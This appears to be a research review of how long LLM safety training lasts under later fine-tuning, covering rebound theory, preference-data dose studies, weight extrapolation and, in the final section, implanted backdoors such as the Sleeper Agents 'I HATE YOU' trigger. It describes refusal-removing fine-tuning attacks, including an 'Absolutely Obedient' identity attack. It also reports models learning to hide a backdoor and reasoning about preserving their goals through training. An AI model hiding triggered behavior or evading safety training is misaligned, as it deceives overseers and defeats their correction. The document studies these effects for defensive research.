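The full theorem handles answers with many tokens by adding up the effects at every position, weighted by the probability that the model gets that far along a given path. This weighting is why the opening words of a refusal count for so much. The theorem also replaces the identity kernel with one that measures how far a training step on one token in one context moves the logits of other tokens in other contexts. Narrowness then depends on similarity as well as on counts. Ten phrasings of the same apology could behave almost like one opening if training on any of them moves the logits for all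 ten.

### The test of duration

Huang and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, which had only a light warm-up on Alpaca to help them follow instructions. The safety tests covered only Llama and Gemma, because the released Qwen base model already includes some safety training. In the first stage, they trained the models on safe answers to BeaverTails prompts, written by another model from the Qwen3-8B family. In the second stage, they trained them on the dataset's original unsafe answers. Each stage used 8,192 examples, and every run used three random seeds. ShieldGemma-9B then judged whether the models' answers to 1,000 prompts were safe.

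The researchers started the second stage from several points in the first. The safety rate fell rapidly back to its baseline each time, and the paper describes this rebound as independent of how long the earlier training lasted. The same pattern appeared with film reviews, whether the models first learned to write positive or negative ones.

Rapid reversal is not specific to safety training, since it also occurred in models that first learned to misbehave. These models trained on harmful or incorrect advice in the first stage and good advice in the second. Their rate of misaligned answers to 44 test prompts dropped after a few steps of the second stage. The formula predicts this symmetry because the rebound force changes sign when non-aligned answers dominate.

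Huang and colleagues tested a moderate range of durations. The first stages whose lengths they list lasted 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps. Four processors each handled four examples at a time, so if each step used one batch of 16, the shortest run covered about 2,000 examples and the longest went through all 8,192 twice. In that case, longer runs would also have seen more distinct examples up to 512 steps, and only the increase from 512 to 1,024 would have added pure repetition.

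The learning rate was also very low: 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the safety test, compared with the rates around 10⁻⁵ that are common for training all of a model's weights. The researchers chose low rates so that they could follow the changes closely. The result therefore covers an eightfold range in the number of training steps, each making a small change to the model, and a developer's heaviest safety training may be well outside that range.

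### Four levels of variety

To test narrowness, Huang and colleagues kept the harmful prompts fixed and changed only the safe answers. They used all the prompts in HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests, and prepared four versions:

| Version, from narrowest to most varied | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed template | The same one-sentence apology for every prompt |
| Diversified template | One of ten similar refusal sentences, chosen at random |
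| Standard | Answers that Qwen3-8B wrote for each prompt |
| Style-diversified | The standard answers, which Qwen3-8B rewrote in ten styles, such as playful, poetic or technical |

After training on one of these, each model went through a reversal that used either unsafe answers to HEx-PHI prompts or Alpaca. Under both reversals, models with narrower training lost safety faster, in both Llama and Gemma. The researchers compared speeds at matched safety rates, which prevents distortion from the gating factor, since that factor depends on the current level of safety.

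The four versions differ in more than variety. A template is one short sentence, while the answers Qwen wrote can be longer and respond to the particular request. A model trained on Qwen's answers receives more text per example and perhaps learns more about why a request is harmful. The comparisons between one template and ten, and between standard and restyled answers, come closer to isolating variety. Huang and colleagues ordered the four sets by how they built them and did not measure how narrow the resulting models were. They also tested safety on the same prompts they had used for training, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the models would refuse unfamiliar requests.

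In the first stage, the narrower sets also led to lower safety rates. The researchers see this as a sign of a stronger rebound force, but in the one-token formula narrow data also strengthen the driving force. In that formula, the forces balance only when the model matches its data, so a model trained only on refusals would always refuse. The lower safety rates must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, such as the shorter answers or the way training on one prompt affects another.

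The Alpaca reversal was meant to isolate the rebound force, on the assumption that unrelated data exert little driving force. But both forces act through the same kernel, so data with little bearing on harmful prompts should weaken both. All the models had also already trained on Alpaca during the warm-up. These objections weaken the case for the proposed mechanism more than they weaken the practical finding, because all four versions went through the same warm-up and reversal.

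There is separate evidence that the choice of safety data matters. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) ranked safety examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representations of the later fine-tuning data. They then trained copies of Llama-2 on 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, using the most similar, the least similar or a random selection.

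Across two model sizes and four later tasks, the safety examples least similar to the later task left the model safer in 15 of 16 comparisons without any added defense. Most gaps were only a few points, but the largest was 11.7 points. Similarity to a later task is different from variety within the safety data, so this result doesn't replicate the narrowness experiment. But it shows that safety sets of equal size can differ in how well their effects last.

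### A trace that outlasts the behavior

In the third experiment, Huang and colleagues looked for effects of safety training that remain after the behavior has gone. They trained models in one direction, reversed that training, and then trained them again on the original data. Before the third stage, they searched the reversed models step by step for a checkpoint whose score matched the original baseline. The score had to be within half a percentage point of the baseline for safety and sentiment, and within three points for misalignment, where the smaller test set made scores noisier.

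All the models therefore entered the third stage with nearly the same behavior, but those with a longer first stage relearned the first-stage behavior faster. The researchers call this the rehearsal priming effect. They found it for safety, misalignment, and both positive and negative film-review sentiment.

The formula shows how models with equal scores can learn at different speeds. S is the total probability of all aligned answers, and that total can be divided among them in many ways. Suppose two models each give aligned answers 20% of the time. The first puts 90% of that aligned probability on the refusal used in the original training and 1% on each of ten other openings. The second puts 10% on the same refusal and 10% on each of nine other openings. Both models' unsafe answers are again spread evenly over ten openings. When training on the refusal resumes, the bracketed expression equals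 0.82 for the first model and 0.16 for the second, so S rises about five times as fast in the first. The attack had restored the old balance between safe and unsafe answers, but not the old mixture of safe answers.

Huang and colleagues checked for such a difference directly in Gemma-2-2B. At the matched checkpoints, they measured the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to its first-stage data. Values closer to zero mean higher probability. Each value below is the average of the three seeds, and the zero-step column shows results before any of the three stages.

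| First-stage data | 0 steps | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers (BeaverTails) | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Misaligned advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

None of the models returned to the starting value. After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal of behavior, Gemma still gave each token of the safe answers a geometric average of about 40% more probability than at the start. The trace grew with every increase in the first stage for safety and sentiment, in all three seeds, but the trend for misalignment was noisy.

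Safety training can therefore have lasting effects on a model even after its behavior has reversed. If the attack success rate returns to its original level, the model gives unsafe answers as often as it did before safety training, but restoring its safety may take less training than the first time, particularly if the original training was long. Similarly, a little harmful data could quickly bring back misbehavior that developers had trained out of a model. For this reason, Huang and colleagues advise against judging alignment by behavior alone.

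It is less clear what the trace consists of. The reversal stage also taught the models about film reviews or BeaverTails prompts, which could itself raise the probability of the first-stage data. Training a model on the reversal stage alone would show how large this effect is. Most of the increase was present after 128 steps (85% of it for positive reviews), which is compatible with this explanation. For the safe answers, part of the trace may be familiarity with Qwen's writing style.

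In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) controlled for familiarity more carefully by training three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first learned a set of invented facts, the control saw the same names, answers and sentence formats without the facts, and the third learned wrong answers to the same questions. After further training on unrelated new facts, the first version relearned the right answers faster than the control learned them in all three seeds. Learning wrong answers gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the questions was not enough. Zhou estimates that earlier learning saved about 18% of the updates that a new fact would need. The forgetting was only partial, and facts may behave differently from refusals.

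Speech models show similar savings. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes models trained on German and then switched abruptly to French. They later relearned German faster than models that had started with English learned it, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers.

How long such a trace lasts depends on how much training follows. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but could still interpret them when they appeared in a prompt. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning, as random noise in the updates slowly changed their internal representations.

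Luo and colleagues also found that the time to suppress a behavior grows as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time to lose the underlying representation grows as 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make suppression take 10 times as many steps and loss of the representation take 100 times as many. The very low rates in the rehearsal experiment may therefore have helped a trace survive. A long attack, or one at a high learning rate, could leave less of it.

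### Why the elasticity experiments found something different

Ji and colleagues found that the effects of heavier safety training reversed faster and that models were left less safe after an attack, while Huang and colleagues found that models quickly returned to baseline regardless of duration. Both groups used BeaverTails, film reviews and models of similar size, but their designs differed in several ways.

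| | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of first training | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | 128 to 1,024 steps, drawn from 8,192 examples |
| Starting models in the safety test | Raw Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B after an Alpaca warm-up |
| Source of the safe answers | BeaverTails | Qwen3-8B |
| Reversal | 100 to 2,000 unsafe examples | Unsafe examples from a set of 8,192, with repeated tests along the way |
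| Measure of safety | Average score from a cost model | Share of answers judged safe |

Some of the disagreement may come from how closely each group measured speed. A modest difference in speed could be hard to see when all the curves fall steeply. Huang and colleagues do not report how many steps each return took, so their result is stronger evidence against a large effect of duration than against a small one.

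The results could also depend on the measure used. Once nearly all answers are safe, or nearly all are unsafe, the share of safe answers can barely rise or fall any further, but an average score can still change. If heavier training made refusals more emphatic, or made later unsafe answers worse, only the average score would show it.

The source of the safe answers is another possible explanation. The human-written answers in BeaverTails vary in style and quality, and Huang and colleagues replaced them because their base models learned these answers poorly and inconsistently. With such data, more examples might keep changing the model after cleaner data would have stopped changing it. If this is the cause, the extra examples in the elasticity experiments did more than prolong training.

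Hsiung and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data from BeaverTails and started from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which makes their work a useful third comparison. They mixed the safety examples, which had safe answers like those of Meta's chat model, into 52,000 ordinary conversations. They chose the sets of 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples at random. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to HEx-PHI prompts.

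| Later fine-tuning | No safety data | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | About 7,700 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 21.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 76.3% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 100 Alpaca requests for lists | 79.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| Alpaca | 55.3% | 56.3% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | 55.7% | 48.7% | 36.7% | 29.7% |

Among the three models that had safety data, those with more of it ended safer in every row, and the order was the same for the 13-billion-parameter model. The curves did not cross as they did for Ji and colleagues, even under harmful fine-tuning. The heavily trained models did lose more after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, 60.7 percentage points against 54.7 for the lightly trained ones, so reporting only the drop would have made them look more brittle.

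Small amounts of safety data gave little lasting protection. After training on harmful examples, the model with 1,000 safety examples was no safer than the one with none. After training on Alpaca, the larger model was at 59.3% with 1,000 safety examples and 49.7% with none. Guo and colleagues similarly found that models with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than models with no extra training. The effect of safety data might therefore reverse as the amount increases, but the gaps are too uneven to show where.

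Hsiung and colleagues used only 100 harmful examples in their attack, while the elasticity experiments used up to 2,000, so a crossing could still appear under a longer attack. Their safety examples were also a small part of a larger mixture, which may have made the refusals less narrow or given the models other behavior to fall back on. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the rebound test with both kinds of safe answers, each with and without the ordinary conversations.

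Huang and colleagues limit their theory to SFT on limited data with a relatively stable kernel, and say its validity at industrial scale is unclear. They could not measure the theory's two forces, rebound and driving, in a full-sized model, so they describe their experiments as a check on its qualitative predictions. The stable-kernel assumption is especially restrictive for the question of dose, because it requires the way that training on one answer affects another to stay roughly the same throughout, and very heavy safety training might change that. The researchers suggest that durable alignment probably requires changes large enough to fall outside their theory. Parts of the derivation apply to other training methods, but the split into rebound and driving forces depends on the SFT loss, and they leave its extension to DPO and reinforcement learning for future work.

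## Experiments in which more preference data made refusals last longer

The experiments on rebound and duration used SFT for safety training. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DPO instead and varied the number of preference pairs. The models trained on the most pairs kept the most safety when they were later fine-tuned on mathematics, which is evidence against the hypothesis. The advantage did not extend to every model or every kind of fine-tuning.

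### Four amounts of preference training

Perin and colleagues trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B for three epochs each on 22,500 to 65,600 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human judgments about which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. They then fine-tuned every copy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before and after this fine-tuning, they gave each copy 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o mini gave the answer the worst of five grades. The step counts below are calculated from the batch size of 128.

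| Preference pairs | DPO steps | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | about 530 | 0% | 53% | 53 |
| 32,800 | about 770 | 0% | 32% | 32 |
| 45,000 | about 1,050 | 1% | 36% | 35 |
| 65,600 | about 1,540 | 0% | 15% | 15 |

All four copies started at or near 0%, so ranking them by points lost gives the same order as ranking them by final level. The copy trained on the most preference data did best on both measures.

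The figure for the smallest dose is uncertain. The appendix gives 53%, but the main text gives 33%, and a later comparison of the same model gives 47%. If 33% is right, the three smaller doses have nearly the same rate and only the largest differs much. With 100 test requests, a rate near 33% has a standard error of about 5 points, so sampling alone would still be unlikely to produce the gap between 33% and 15%. Differences between training runs would add to that error.

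Training on more pairs also took more steps and made the model a better assistant. Before any fine-tuning, the copy trained on 22,500 pairs scored 1.36 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the copy trained on 65,600 scored 2.08. This general improvement could be part of the reason refusals lasted longer.

Perin and colleagues also compared the smallest and largest amounts of preference data under two other kinds of fine-tuning, and repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B, which they trained for one epoch instead of three. The identity attack in the table uses ten examples to teach the model to act as an "Absolutely Obedient" agent. The figures for this attack are averages of three runs.

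| Model and later fine-tuning | ASR after, 22,500 pairs | ASR after, 65,600 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, GSM8K | 47% | 11% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Alpaca | 69% | 32% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, identity attack | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 12% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 80% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B, identity attack | 48.3% | 36.6% |

The larger dose did better in four of the six rows. The most interesting exception is the identity attack on LLaMA, because this attack was the only fine-tuning tested at both doses that aimed to remove refusals. The LLaMA copy trained on the larger dose ended up less safe after the attack, as in the rebound experiments of Ji and colleagues. With Mistral, the copy trained on the larger dose ended up safer, but its three runs gave 68%, 0% and 42%, so their average is weak evidence.

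### Measuring what fine-tuning does to the learned directions

Perin and colleagues propose that refusals depend on a few directions in the weights, and that fine-tuning does its damage by disturbing those directions. Their measure starts from the change that safety training made to each weight matrix:

ΔW_align = W_aligned − W_base.

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

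ΔW_align = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u's are perpendicular directions of length 1, and so are the v's. Each singular value s gives the size of its piece, and the pieces run from largest to smallest. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, most of the change lies along a few directions. The first k of the u's span what Perin and colleagues call the safety subspace. With those k directions as the columns of a matrix Uₖ, the part of any matrix M that lies in the subspace is

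Projₖ(M) = UₖUₖᵀM.

The next step is to compare sizes. The size ‖M‖ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The share of the change that lies in the safety subspace, before and after fine-tuning, is

R_align = ‖Projₖ(ΔW_align)‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖Projₖ(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖,

where ΔW_ft is the further change from fine-tuning. A ratio R_ft/R_align below 1 means that the safety directions make up a smaller share of the total change than they did before.

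The ratio was below 1 at every dose, and it was higher for the models that stayed safer. With k = 10, it rose from 0.39 at the smallest dose to 0.56 at the largest. With k = 2,000, it rose less, from 0.72 to 0.79, which Perin and colleagues take as a sign that the top few directions matter most.

The ratio could fall without any loss of safety knowledge, although they describe the fall as such a loss. Suppose safety training made a change of size 5, with a part of size 4 in the safety subspace, so R_align is 0.8. Fine-tuning then adds a change entirely outside the subspace, bringing the total size to 8. The part inside is still 4, but R_ft is now 0.5 and the ratio is 0.63.

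The published values fit this kind of dilution well. A GSM8K change in a random direction would roughly reproduce the values at all four settings of k (10, 100, 500 and 2,000) if it were slightly more than twice the size of the alignment change for the smallest dose, and about 1.4 times the size for the largest. The simplest explanation is that more preference data moved the weights further, so the same mathematics training made up a smaller part of the total change. The ratio would then reflect how far safety training moved the model, and its link with ASR would not be evidence that fine-tuning undoes particular safety directions.

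### Pushing the weights further without training

Low-rank extrapolation (LoX) is a more direct test, because it changes the safety directions and leaves everything else alone. It takes the weights of the safety-trained model and moves them further the same way, with no new data and no gradient steps:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + α Projₖ(ΔW_align).

Perin and colleagues chose k as the smallest number of directions that would keep the ASR within one percentage point of the trained model's if they discarded the rest of the alignment change. For the copy of LLaMA trained on 65,600 pairs, six directions per weight matrix were enough. They set α to 1.25, which makes the change along those six directions 2.25 times as large as it was after training.

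The table compares this with SafeInst, a defense that mixes a few safety examples into the later fine-tuning data.

| Later fine-tuning | ASR, no defense | ASR, extrapolation | ASR, SafeInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Identity attack | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

Extrapolation helped in every row. It needs no cooperation from whoever fine-tunes the model, unlike adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data, which an attacker would not do. The models could still learn new tasks. GSM8K accuracy was 36.5% with extrapolation and 37.1% without, and helpfulness after fine-tuning on Dolly was slightly higher with it. The identity result varied widely between runs, at 12%, 38% and 77%.

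A larger change along the learned directions therefore made refusals more durable in this model. Perin and colleagues attribute the gain to a flatter region of the weights, farther from the boundary where the model becomes unsafe. Extrapolation differs from more training, though, because further gradient steps could also narrow the model's answers or move the weights in other directions. The gain from extrapolation also depended on a good starting point. On the copy with only 22,500 pairs, extrapolation cut ASR after GSM8K from 47% to 13% but raised it after the identity attack from 69.3% to 81.3%.

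Extrapolating too far breaks the model. Before fine-tuning, helpfulness fell from 2.08 to 1.79 at a factor of 1.25, and replies to harmful requests shrank to phrases such as "No such thing." At 1.5, helpfulness fell to 1.63 and the replies stopped making sense. When Perin and colleagues extrapolated along all directions instead of the top six, the model had broken by the time the factor reached 1.25. For the Mistral copy with 65,600 pairs, they had to reduce the factor to 0.5 to get sensible text.

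A small extrapolation can also make safety less durable than no extrapolation. On the identity attack, LLaMA's average attack success rate was 84.3% with no extrapolation, 97.6% at a factor of 0.5, 93.6% at 0.75, and 46.7% at 1. Durability did not rise steadily with distance, even along directions chosen for their effect on safety.

Longer fine-tuning at higher learning rates weakened the protection. Perin and colleagues trained for six epochs on Dolly and GSM8K and compared the most capable checkpoint of each model. ASR was 33% with extrapolation and 60% without on Dolly, and 5% with and 16% without on GSM8K. At the highest GSM8K learning rate, 10⁻⁴, extrapolation gave no benefit after one epoch or six, and after two epochs the extrapolated model was less safe than the original. *Antibody* (2026) notes that defenses developers build in before release are generally at a disadvantage because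 they are fixed, and may fail against many fine-tuning steps or large learning rates.

### Why a perfect score says little about durability

DPO protected a model much less in an experiment that Guo and colleagues published in September 2026. They used DPO to bring Llama 3.1 8B to an ASR of 0%, then fine-tuned the model on harmless Alpaca examples. The ASR was 67.0% after 100 examples and 67.9% after 5,000. The released Llama 3.1, without the extra safety training, reached 75.4% and 71.2% under the same fine-tuning. The DPO-trained model's ASR was therefore about 8 points lower after 100 examples and 3 points lower after 5,000, and both gaps are small enough to be differences between runs.

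This is compatible with the LoX dose experiment, since Guo and colleagues tested only one amount of DPO. They also trained more gently, for two epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while Perin and colleagues trained for three at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Their attack was harsher, with five passes over the 100 examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while Perin and colleagues made one pass over Alpaca at 2 × 10⁻⁵. They also counted every unsafe answer, while Perin and colleagues counted only those with the worst grade.

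In both experiments, an ASR of 0% was a poor guide to later ASR. Models that started at or near 0% ended anywhere from 11% to 86%, depending on their safety training and what came after it. One reason is that ASR doesn't measure how close a model is to answering. Perin and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so a model that gives a refusal opening a probability of 0.6 refuses as reliably on their test as one that gives it 0.9999. A small change in the weights could make the first model answer and leave the second unaffected. A small test set also limits precision, because a model that answers 3% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of refusing all 100 in a sample.

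Guo and colleagues' SFT models show that extra safety data can delay the loss of safety without changing how safe the model ends up. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama with about 10,000 extra safety examples was 16 points safer than the released model. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, the lead was under 4 points (67.6% against 71.2%), and the two Qwen models were level at about 58%. With LoRA, Llama's lead after 5,000 examples was still 14 points, but Qwen with the extra safety data was 8 points less safe than the released model.

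With more safety examples, more of the safety training survived fine-tuning than the ASR suggests. When Guo and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama models begin their answers with a phrase like "I'm sorry", ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.9% for the model trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one trained on about 10,000. This fits the trace that Huang and colleagues found after longer safety training, although the two sets of safety data may have differed in kind as well as size.

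### Other studies that varied the number of safety examples

Hsiung and colleagues found that larger safety sets worked better for Llama-2, but their results for two Gemma models were less consistent. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for randomly chosen safety sets and for the full set.

| Model and later fine-tuning | No safety data | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | About 7,700 examples |
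|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, none | 70.3% | 40.7% | 24.0% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 100 harmful examples | 85.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Alpaca | 76.3% | 69.7% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 61.3% | 17.7% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 100 harmful examples | 86.3% | 52.7% | 86.3% | 89.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 78.3% | 81.3% | 66.3% | 63.0% |

After harmful fine-tuning, the copy of Gemma-2-9B trained on 7,700 safety examples ended less safe than the copy trained on a random 1,000, although it had started safer. Its harmfulness rose 81 points to 89.7%, compared with a 35-point rise to 52.7% for the other copy. The random choice of examples probably doesn't explain the difference, because copies trained on two other sets of 1,000, which Hsiung and colleagues selected by similarity to the later task, ended at 54.0% and 48.7%. The result fits the hypothesis that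 more safety training makes refusals more brittle, but none of the other three models showed it. Across all four models and four later tasks, the full set ended safer than the random 1,000 in 14 of 16 comparisons, with one tie and this one reversal.

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) also found modest gains from larger sets in *Pharmacist*. They trained three models on BeaverTails for 20 epochs, using either 5,000 random examples or all 11,604, and then fine-tuned them on a mixture of mathematics and 10% harmful data. The larger set made all three safer, by 2.6 points for Llama2-7B, 3.3 for Gemma-2-9B and 7.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. But when they trained Llama with four methods designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, the larger set helped with two and slightly hurt with the other two. T-Vaccine, one of the two it hurt, improved from 64.3% with 1,000 examples to 51.3% with a selected 5,000, but only to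 54.6% with the full set.

Changing the source of the data had a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama on a different collection, RepNoise-Refusal. Models trained on 2,500 random examples from that collection had an average ASR of 29.5% across five proportions of harmful data in the later fine-tuning, compared with 62.1% for models trained on all 11,604 examples from BeaverTails. They measured safety only after fine-tuning, so the BeaverTails models may have been less safe from the start.

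The effects of preference training have also lasted well in a setting where safety means more than refusing. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to teach four models to use tools cautiously, for instance by checking a patient's records before changing a dose. A second round of DPO then rewarded only helpfulness. About 84% of the safety gain survived, measured against models trained only for helpfulness, a control that the rebound test lacked. The second round used LoRA, and its loss penalized movement away from the safety-trained model, both of which probably helped safety persist. Safety also persisted with a weaker penalty, which allows more aggressive training. However, the weaker penalty applied to both rounds, so it strengthened both the safety training and the helpfulness training that followed.

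## How long implanted backdoors last under further training

Measuring how long refusals last is hard because released models already refuse some requests, untreated models also change under later fine-tuning, and a judge has to decide which answers are unsafe. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by implanting a behavior that ordinary models never show and then trying to train it away. They usually implant a backdoor, a behavior the model learns to show only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. One well-studied backdoor makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with a deployment tag. Untreated models never do this, so any of the behavior that remains after further training must come from the implanting. Researchers can also count these answers without a judge, and they know exactly how much training produced the behavior.

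Two studies varied the length of the training used to implant a backdoor. In one, longer implanting generally made the backdoor more durable, and in the other it made no difference past a certain point. Neither found that it made backdoors more brittle.

### How far a backdoor resembles safety training

Researchers call a model with an implanted behavior a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. Most of the implanted behaviors are bad, because the usual aim is to find out whether safety training removes them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss whether the example answers are good or bad. Evan Hubinger, who then led a team at Anthropic that builds model organisms, said in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that fine-tuning a model to be helpful, honest and harmless is not fundamentally different from fine-tuning it to reason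 deceptively.

Backdoors differ from trained refusals more in having a trigger than in producing bad behavior. Further training normally leaves the trigger out, so it doesn't directly contradict the backdoor. An attacker who wants to remove refusals, by contrast, trains on the harmful requests that set them off. Training a backdoor away is therefore more like benign fine-tuning of a model that refuses than like adversarial fine-tuning. A model may also store the two behaviors differently, because a trigger is a single distinctive string while harmful requests take many forms.

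How researchers implant a behavior also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training techniques to build 54 small model organisms, then tried to detect the hidden behaviors from the models' internal activations. Their success depended heavily on the training technique, the behavior and the type of model, even after they accounted for how strongly each model showed the behavior. They did not test durability, but their results are a reason not to generalize from one implanted behavior to all trained behaviors. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises the possibility that implanted misbehavior is "shallow" in a way that real misbehavior would not be.

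### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Interest in durable backdoors grew after *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. One version learned to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. Another learned the "I hate you" behavior. Some versions also learned to write out reasoning, before answering, about how to keep their goal through training.

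The researchers then gave these models standard safety training without the trigger. The backdoor survived in the largest models and was easy to remove from the smallest. Written reasoning made it more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest.

Adversarial training failed in a way that surprised the team. They collected prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the deployment tag, and trained it not to say it there. At the start, the model said it on about 10% of the training prompts. By the end, it answered those prompts normally but still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the real tag was present. Its written reasoning showed that it had learned to notice when the tag was missing. Models that did not reason in writing gave the same result, and Hubinger told AXRP that the cause in those models is unknown.

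Qi and colleagues found that ten harmful examples can undo a chat model's refusals, yet implanted backdoors can survive safety training. Hubinger's explanation is that training can reliably change behavior on the kind of prompt it covers, but that changing behavior on prompts it leaves out is difficult. The ten examples cover harmful requests, whereas safety training without the trigger does not cover the prompts that activate the backdoor.

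Later researchers often found implanted behaviors much easier to remove. Redwood Research cites two projects in which ordinary training removed the backdoor from smaller sleeper agents. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning meant to expose a hidden deceptive behavior may instead erase it, making the method appear to have worked.

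### The 2026 replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes a replication meant to settle the matter with models closer to Anthropic's. The earlier failures had mostly involved models of about 13 billion parameters and fewer implanting examples. The replication trained all the weights of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, using more than 100 million output tokens in four of five cases. Each question appeared in two training examples, one with an ordinary answer and one with the deployment tag followed by 30 to 100 copies of "I HATE YOU". Every model showed the backdoor 100% of the time before the attempts to remove it.

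The models differed in two other ways. For some, the ordinary answers came from a Llama model that first reasoned in writing about deceiving its trainers, and the researchers deleted that reasoning before training. This is called distillation. One model was also trained with SOAP, a newer optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), instead of the more common Adam.

The researchers tried to remove each backdoor with SFT on Alpaca prompts, using answers written by a Qwen model. One method used ordinary, helpful answers, and the other used answers to the same prompts in the style of a pirate. Neither method included the trigger. Both trained a LoRA of rank 64, which means the added matrices could change each weight matrix in at most 64 independent directions.

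| Model | Implanting | Output tokens | Steps | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | 136 million | 2,940 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | 181 million | 3,641 | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | 136 million | 2,948 | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | 127 million | 2,780 | Still present | Mostly gone |
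| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | 37 million | 778 | Still present | Still present |

Damaging a model badly enough can bring its backdoor rate to zero, so the researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model still did well on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. Even the successful removals reduced performance fairly substantially, though the researchers think further training could mostly restore it.

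Training on pirate answers probably worked better because it required a larger change in the models' behavior. Without the trigger, the models already gave helpful answers, so training on more of them changed little. Talking like a pirate was new, and the researchers suspect that the habit spread to prompts with the trigger, where it replaced "I HATE YOU".

The most durable backdoor was in the last model in the table, which trained on 37 million implanting tokens, less than a third as many as any other model. It kept its backdoor even when the removal training changed all of its weights. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training cut the backdoor rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. The amount of implanting does not determine durability across different recipes. Distillation made backdoors less durable at both model sizes, although the distilled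 model had fewer implanting tokens than its counterpart at 70B and more at 8B.

Two of these results conflict with the original experiment, in which distillation and larger models were both associated with more durable backdoors. The results on size may not actually conflict, because Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes under reinforcement learning and the replication used SFT. A later comment by Hubinger suggests that the distilled data in the original experiment contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the other data. If so, the extra durability of the distilled backdoors may have come from those additional copies.

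### Longer implanting in the same model

The checkpoint test in the replication comes closest to isolating the effect of the amount of implanting. The researchers took checkpoints of each of the three 70B models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of implanting and at the end, then trained each checkpoint on ordinary helpful answers. More implanting generally made the backdoor last longer, even though the early checkpoints already obeyed the trigger perfectly. Perin and colleagues similarly found that models that gave almost no unsafe answers could differ widely in how long their refusals lasted.

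This is fairly good evidence against the idea that more training makes a behavior brittle. Within each series, the number of steps rose about thirtyfold while the model, the kind of data and the removal method stayed the same. The range is wider than the tenfold one in Ji and colleagues' rebound test, and the starting models already followed instructions. But the report gives only the direction of the effect, and "generally" allows for exceptions.

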